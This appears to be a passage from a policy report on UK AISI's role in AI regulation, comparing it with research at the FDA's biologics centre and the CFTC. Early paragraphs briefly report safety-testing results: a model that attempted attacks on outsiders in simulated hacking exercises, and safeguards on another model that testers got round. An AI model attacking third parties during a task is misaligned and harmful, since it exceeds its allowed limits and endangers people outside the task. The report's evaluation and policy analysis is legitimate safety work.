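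These answers make the institute sound like part of a system of control, but it has no power to control anything. A government can also keep gathering evidence indefinitely, because there will always be a newer model to test.

But ministers had other reasons to wait. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker said that Britain feared holding back growth and pointed to the damage regulation had done to innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At the party conference, Narayan's own argument against a bill was about copyright and data centres. The government might well have delayed for these reasons alone, even if UK AISI had never existed.

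The institute's findings have also made it harder to defend delaying a law. MPs who want one can cite its tests, its incident report and now its directors' letter. The directors told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make an AI model consistently do what its developers intend, which an institute that existed mainly to reassure people would be unlikely to say.

A stronger reply from defenders of research is that regulators need tested methods before they can write rules. A law might, for example, ban any model that attacked outsiders in more than 10% of simulated hacking exercises. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of attempted attacks from 52% to 8% in the scenarios where it had behaved worst, so whether the model complied with the law would depend on that sentence. A company would choose the wording that let its model pass, and a regulator who had never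 run the experiment might not notice.

The EU has had a similar problem. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. People still had to develop methods after the law was passed, but the law gave them a deadline.

This reply justifies delaying only those rules that depend on a test score. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers or give UK AISI access to their models before researchers settle how to measure deception. All three are among the ten gaps the committee identified. If ministers reject even these rules because the science is young, they are using research as an excuse not to legislate.

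#### Avoiding conflict with companies

UK AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they can stop sending it models. Anthropic's earlier refusal came within weeks of the institute's incident report, which had named the company's Mythos 5. No public evidence connects the two events, but the institute's staff must know that under a voluntary system a company could punish a critical report by withholding its models.

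The institute has nevertheless published findings that companies would dislike. It released its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, four days after news of the White House request and in the middle of the 17-day interruption. It was a bad time to annoy OpenAI, but the timing is only moderately good evidence of independence, since the report must have been nearly finished by then and OpenAI had already used early results in its own system card. The institute also found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, as a speaker in the Lords pointed out in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

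The institute's October guidance on gaps in training and evaluation, summarised in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), contains no mandatory requirements. This is weak evidence of timidity, because the institute has no power to mandate anything. Stronger evidence would be advice that left out practices the institute privately thought necessary, but outsiders cannot check for such omissions.

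Personal connections could also make officials gentler with companies. In September, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. ARIA is separate from UK AISI, so the case is not direct evidence about the institute's tests, but it shows that the government and the companies recruit from the same small group of people.

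One argument for the voluntary system is that companies also benefit from it. Expert testing may reveal a dangerous flaw before a criminal finds it, and companies can tell customers that a government examined the model. A developer that withdrew after every bad result would lose these benefits and attract suspicion. That gives UK AISI some freedom to criticise, especially while several developers take part and a refusal would stand out.

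Legal powers should give the AI Office more freedom, because it can fine a company that stops cooperating. But a developer can still withhold a model from Europe, and the American government can press the Commission to be lenient, just as it pressed the companies to keep models from Britain. Contractors may also be wary of offending developers that could hire them later. There are too few European cases so far to show whether officials with legal powers publish harsher findings than officials without them.

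### An anchor for private testing firms

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggested that UK AISI should rely less on early access and do more to support private firms that test AI. They want it to supply the industry's common tools and help create steady demand for testing. Inspect could become the standard software, so new firms would not have to build their own. UK AISI would also help decide what the government should require from firms that test AI for critical services such as energy and water. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies in other fields, could then certify the firms that met those requirements.

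Their proposal would add testers without making them all civil servants. They reported that the British industry already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Even if the two sums measure slightly different things, that would be very fast growth, and it is unlikely unless many more customers have to buy tests. A law requiring independent verification would create such customers, as would strict rules for government purchases.

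If a developer chooses and pays its own private tester, a firm that finds too many faults may lose the contract to a more lenient one. Certification can exclude incompetent firms, but an experienced firm can still be lenient. The government could reduce this problem by assigning testers to developers, or by having UK AISI repeat a random sample of the tests. Repeating 5 out of every 100 tests would cost far less than repeating them all, and a careless firm would still risk being caught.

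The proposal would also shift UK AISI's researchers towards writing requirements and checking other people's tests, which is close to a regulator's work. Some might enjoy this less than testing a model that nobody outside its developer has seen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that doing less pre-release testing would free some capacity, but they warn against overstretching the technical staff and accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. Private firms would have no more right than UK AISI to see unreleased models unless Parliament gave them one.

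## Older American regulators whose staff publish research

Scientists at what is now the biologics centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both done research and judged companies' applications for more than 75 years. Economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, also published research for decades, until a complaint in December 2012 led the agency to stop them.

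### How the biologics centre combines research and review

The FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research decides whether vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies can go on sale. These products are usually made with living cells or organisms, so they are harder to produce consistently than ordinary pills. The centre's researcher-reviewers run laboratories and also examine how companies make new products and test their quality, according to FDA's *Science & Research (Biologics)*. Elkins's *Overview of CBER Research and Site Visits* describes a review team in which other specialists judge the clinical trials, toxicology and statistics, so a researcher-reviewer's opinion is very important for only part of an application.

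Gene therapy shows how the two jobs fit together. Some therapies use an adenovirus, a common type of virus, to carry genes into a patient's cells. Companies and universities had no standard way to measure the dose, so when one trial had more side effects than another, nobody could tell whether the therapy was worse or the patients had received more of it. The centre led a project with industry and academic scientists to create a reference sample, which laboratories around the world can now use to check their measurements.

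Reviewing also gives the scientists ideas for research. They see confidential applications from competing companies, so they can notice when several companies have the same problem. They can then study the problem in their own laboratories and publish the results without naming the companies.

The best-known outside assessment of this arrangement is *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), from the FDA Science Board, which advises the head of the FDA. The board asked a group of experts from universities, companies and other agencies whether the FDA's science was good enough for its job. The group reported that researcher-reviewers made up 10 to 15% of the biologics centre's staff and split their time about equally between research and reviews.

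That split does not seem to have changed much. In later slides, the FDA says reviews take up to about 50% of the scientists' time. The share of staff with both duties may have grown, since the agency puts it at about 20% in another undated presentation. These are rough official averages, and one scientist's year could differ greatly from another's.

Even the 2007 figures are uncertain. If about 120 people spent half their time on research, that equals 60 full-time jobs, or 7% of the centre's 843 positions. But the report also says that all 343 laboratory staff divided their time this way, which would raise research's share to about 20%. The count of 120 may leave out technicians and other junior staff.

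### Fees, deadlines and research time

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would review their applications. The fees paid for many more reviewers. Over the same period, the number of staff whom taxpayers funded fell, as the FDA Science Board's figures for the biologics centre show (they leave out field staff):

| Year | Positions funded by taxes | Positions funded by fees | Total |
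|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 718 | 0 | 718 |
| 1997 | 640 | 204 | 844 |
| 2001 | 561 | 248 | 809 |
| 2003 | 701 | 274 | 975 |
| 2007 | 592 | 251 | 843 |

Between 1992 and 2001 the centre's total staff grew by 13%, but its tax-funded staff fell by 22%. The fees paid for reviews of new products, so most other work depended on taxes. Staff numbers fell after 2003, but by less than the 216 positions transferred to the FDA's drug centre.

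The fees could have helped research by paying for reviewers whom taxes used to fund, which would have freed tax money for the FDA's laboratories, but only if Congress had kept up its own funding. The FDA Science Board found that Congress had not, and that few people noticed because they looked only at the FDA's total budget.

The deadlines had a more direct effect on the scientists, who told the group that they missed conferences and training to meet their review targets. The centre's 120 or so researcher-reviewers covered 42 fields of science, fewer than three per field on average. Only three of its lead researchers had enough expertise in genomics, and only one in nanotechnology, so when a company submitted a product in one of these fields, hardly anyone else could review it. The group did not measure how much laboratory time the scientists lost, but experiments have no such targets and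 are as easy to postpone as conferences and training.

The biologics centre also got about 70% of its money for temporary research staff, supplies and equipment from outside organisations, mostly the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. This let the centre do more with a small budget, but a scientist who needs NIH money has a reason to choose questions that interest NIH. Fellows' jobs are also less secure, because the FDA pays them from laboratory budgets and outside funds that can change every year.

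At the biologics centre, the evidence suggests that reviews take time from research and training. Critics of government research worry about the reverse, that papers will delay reviews. But companies pay for reviews and will complain if they are late, so staff would be expected to put reviews first.

Judging reviewers by speed is also risky. The Science Board's group warned that the resulting pressure on scientists could make drugs less safe. A reviewer who spends an extra week checking a strange result looks slow, even if the check prevents a serious mistake.

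### What outside reviewers found

The group concluded that the FDA as a whole could no longer do its job properly. It found serious weaknesses almost everywhere, except possibly in some drug and medical device reviews that companies' fees supported. Its members were mostly scientists and research executives, and the chair was a vice president of the drug company Eli Lilly, so they probably started with a high opinion of research. They also had reason to want a better-funded FDA, which could approve companies' products faster. Still, their detailed findings are useful evidence about whether research leads a regulator to neglect its duties.

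A shortage of money explains the FDA's problems with food inspection and food research much better than competition between the two does. If research had been taking resources from inspection, the worst neglect should have been in the parts of the FDA that did the most research. It was in food safety, where the FDA had cut inspections by 78% over 35 years and visited food manufacturers at most once every ten years. The food centre's research was also in trouble. Its director said it could no longer produce the nutrition science it needed, and its workforce had fallen from 950 in 2003 to 771 in 2007.

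The evidence that research improves reviews is weaker. The group said that poorly trained scientists tend to avoid risk, which leads to slow decisions, no decision or the wrong one. It praised the biologics centre for making its laboratory scientists take part in reviews and factory inspections. But it did not compare the centre's decisions with those of reviewers who did no research.

The FDA's drug centre, by comparison, approved 101 prescription medicines in 2006, and in 2007 only 54 of its roughly 2,300 staff were laboratory-based scientists. A regulator can evidently review many products without doing much research. Biologics may need more research because they depend so heavily on how companies make them. A good test would be to give similar applications to researcher-reviewers and full-time reviewers, then count the manufacturing faults each group missed.

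#### Recruiting and keeping scientists

Turnover among FDA scientists in important fields was twice as high as at other government agencies. The biologics centre seemed to be doing much better, and the group was impressed by how long its scientists stayed and how well they got along. Elkins, the centre's associate director for science, lists recruitment and retention as benefits of its research programme. This is moderately good evidence that the chance to do research helps, and it fits the finding that many scientists will accept lower pay for scientific freedom.

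However, many of the centre's scientists then worked on the NIH campus, near their collaborators and a wide range of seminars. The group feared that a planned move to another site would damage morale. If the group was right, people stayed partly for the company of other scientists, which an employer could offer without letting them publish.

Research also cannot protect an agency from political decisions. In 2025, amid job cuts across the American government, 325 people left the biologics centre between the end of June and the end of September and only 101 joined, according to BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*. A commentator quoted by RAPS, a society for people who work on medical regulation, said that the drug and biologics centres together had shrunk from 7,400 employees to 6,100 in a year. The remaining staff would have to be about 20% more productive to do the same work. If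 the review targets stay the same, research will be among the easiest things to cut.

#### Checking whether the research is useful

The centre has a fairly good way to stop its scientists from pursuing papers of little practical value. Every four years, outside experts visit to question each lead researcher and read a written account of the researcher's past work and future plans. They judge the quality and relevance of the work, allowing for how much reviewing the researcher had to do. An advisory committee then accepts, amends or rejects the experts' report, which managers use when dividing money and staff.

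The visitors are mostly specialists in the same fields, so they are better at judging the science than at noticing a late or careless review. An institute that copied the system would benefit from including someone among the visitors who relies on its regulatory decisions.

The rest of the FDA lacked such consistent checks in 2007, and progress was slow. Gaffney (2012) reported in *Agency Deficiencies Focus of Newly Proposed Scientific Subcommittee* that five years later the Science Board was still considering whether to set up another group to revisit the same problems.

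### West Nile virus and the case for outside research

After West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999, blood banks had no way to test donations for it. The biologics centre's laboratories made and checked reference samples of the virus. A company developing a blood test can use such samples to measure how little virus its test can detect, and a regulator can use them to compare tests from different companies. The centre's laboratory experiments also helped officials write guidance for protecting the blood supply. According to the FDA Science Board, this work began before others suspected that the virus could spread through transfusions. American blood banks now screen donations for the virus.

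A university could have made the samples, but it would have needed a reason to start before anyone knew of a problem. A company would have had little reason to help its competitors. The FDA could also act on the results immediately. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation* (2017), an article by the centre's staff, says that researcher-reviewers quickly pass their findings to companies through everyday advice. An outside contractor would have to send the results to an official, who would need to understand them well enough to give that advice.

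The Science Board's group nevertheless made a good case for sending more research outside the agency. It thought the FDA could never hire and keep all the specialists it needed, and that universities and other agencies had far more of them. It recommended competitive grants for outside researchers, one-year posts for visiting academics, and a reserve of experts whom the FDA could call on in an emergency. The FDA would still make the decisions about products.

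This would suit a field such as nanotechnology, where the biologics centre had one qualified lead researcher and could not justify hiring ten. It is less suitable for work that requires confidential applications from several companies. The FDA would also have to judge the outsiders' work, as the EU AI Office judges its contractors' work.

Moving research to a separate government laboratory does not necessarily solve the problem either. The FDA has one in Arkansas, the National Center for Toxicological Research, which had 115 scientists with doctorates in 2007. The group found that distance made it hard to connect the laboratory's work with the rest of the FDA, and that other agencies funded and directed much of its research. Some members wanted to take it out of the FDA. The laboratory's scientists could publish, but they did not spend half their week reviewing products and learning what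 the reviewers needed to know.

### How the CFTC stopped its economists

The CFTC's economists had studied futures markets almost continuously since 1976 and had produced more than 100 papers. Their job descriptions included contributing to the academic literature. Visiting academics could use confidential records showing what individual traders did. The research covered subjects such as high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

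In December 2012 the agency received a complaint that economists had misused these records. The complaint came from CME Group, a large exchange operator that the CFTC regulates, according to GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program*. After a two-day review, managers shut the research programme and banned economists from publishing or presenting any papers.

The worry about confidentiality was reasonable, because a paper can reveal a trader's secrets without giving a name or an individual figure. Suppose a paper reports that the three largest traders in a market held 10,000 contracts between them. If two of them have already disclosed holdings of 4,000 and 3,500, anyone can work out that the third held 2,500.

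The agency's chairman asked its inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate. The CFTC's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014) explains that the law allowed economists to use the records for research. Investigators did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had misused the records, but the agency controlled who could use or remove the data so poorly that they could not rule out misuse either. Controls were poor throughout the agency, so it was unfair to treat this as a problem with research alone.

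#### What the suspension cost

The agency's new system for checking papers was very slow. By October 2013 managers had approved only three of 24 waiting papers. They approved four more shortly before the inspector general's final report in February 2014 and another five by the end of March, for a total of 12 in about 15 months. Some of the papers that waited more than eight months needed little checking because they contained no grouped confidential data.

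The loss of staff was more serious. The number of economists in the research programme fell from 39 in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014, according to the blog of Themis Trading, a brokerage firm. Zwirb noted in *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress* that the inspector general later put the loss at about two thirds of the economists connected with the office. Themis also quoted an anonymous professor who said that some young academics could not publish their research and had more trouble finding jobs as a result. This second-hand evidence is easy to believe, because universities judge young economists mainly by their papers.

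The inspector general made a similar point, calling published research "the coin of the realm in academia" and warning that the CFTC could lose the help of qualified academics. The timing was also bad, because Congress had recently made the agency responsible for much of the $400 trillion swaps market and it had a large amount of new trading data to analyse. The inspector general reported no improvement in other work that might have made up for the loss, but the investigation was not designed to look for one.

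Two years later, a follow-up in the CFTC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2016) found some progress, but said the office had restricted potentially controversial research and had difficulty filling economist vacancies. It recommended bringing back visiting scholars, protecting time for research, and setting standard deadlines for deciding whether economists could publish a paper. It also told the agency not to prohibit research on any topic relevant to its mission.

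The CFTC's experience is some of the best evidence that a ban on publishing makes recruitment harder, because the agency had a long record of research before the ban and struggled to hire afterwards. But the agency had also ended many academics' access to its data, and its budget was under pressure. Economists may have stayed away because of how it treated their colleagues, even if they had little interest in publishing themselves.

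The CFTC took years to rebuild the research programme it had closed in two days. A later *Mission Statement* for its economists includes publishing their findings, and the agency's website again invites proposals from outside academics on a page called *Collaboration with Researchers*.

If the agency had logged who opened each file and what they copied, it could have checked the complaint and let the unaffected papers go ahead. UK AISI also holds companies' secrets, and a developer could make the same accusation against its researchers.

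### How far the comparison with AI holds

All three kinds of regulator or institute compete for scarce specialists. The biologics centre had one nanotechnology expert, who was in much the same position as an AI evaluator who is the only person on staff able to test for a particular danger.

These regulators also work in fields where companies may know more than the government. The Science Board's group found that in 2007 the FDA's methods for evaluating drugs had hardly changed in half a century, although drug discovery had moved from studying cells to studying molecules and genes. AI institutes' methods could become outdated in the same way, but within months.

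Confidential company material, such as product applications, trading records and unreleased models, makes government research unusually valuable but also gives companies a good reason to object when researchers publish. At the CFTC, one company's objection was enough to stop papers that did not contain the sensitive data.

#### Legal powers

A company cannot sell a vaccine in the United States unless it gives the FDA the evidence it asks for, and exchanges must send trading data to the CFTC. UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, so combining publishing with independence would probably be harder in Britain than the record of the FDA's biologics centre suggests.

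CME was legally required to keep sending the CFTC its data, but its complaint still led the agency's managers to stop the research. Likewise, a law that gave UK AISI access to models would not protect the institute's papers unless the law also specified who could block them, for what reasons and for how long.

#### Settled methods

FDA reviewers mostly know what to ask for. A company has to show how it makes a vaccine, how it checks each batch and what happened in clinical trials. AI evaluators are still working out which settings and instructions make a fair test, so an AI institute has to do more research for each model it tests than the FDA does for each vaccine it reviews. The biologics centre's 7 to 20% is therefore not a suitable limit for an AI institute.

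Established methods can also be wrong. Some mumps vaccines can cause meningitis, and laboratories used to test for this risk in monkeys. Scientists at the biologics centre and a British laboratory confirmed that the monkey test did not predict the risk to people. The centre then developed a rodent test that did, and by 2007 it was working with the World Health Organization to confirm that it was reliable. Without its own researchers, the FDA might have kept relying on the monkey test.

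A vaccine can remain in use for many years after approval, but a new AI model may replace an old one within months. So reviewing research every four years would be far too slow for an AI institute, which might need to check every six months whether its tests still work.

The biologics centre's experience with fees is more directly useful. If a government charged AI developers for testing, it would have to include research time in the price from the start. If a regulator needed 100 staff-years of testing a year and its staff spent a fifth of their time on research, the fees would have to pay for 125 people. If they paid for only 100, the regulator would be 20 staff-years short on testing, and its staff would probably have to give up their research time to make up the difference.
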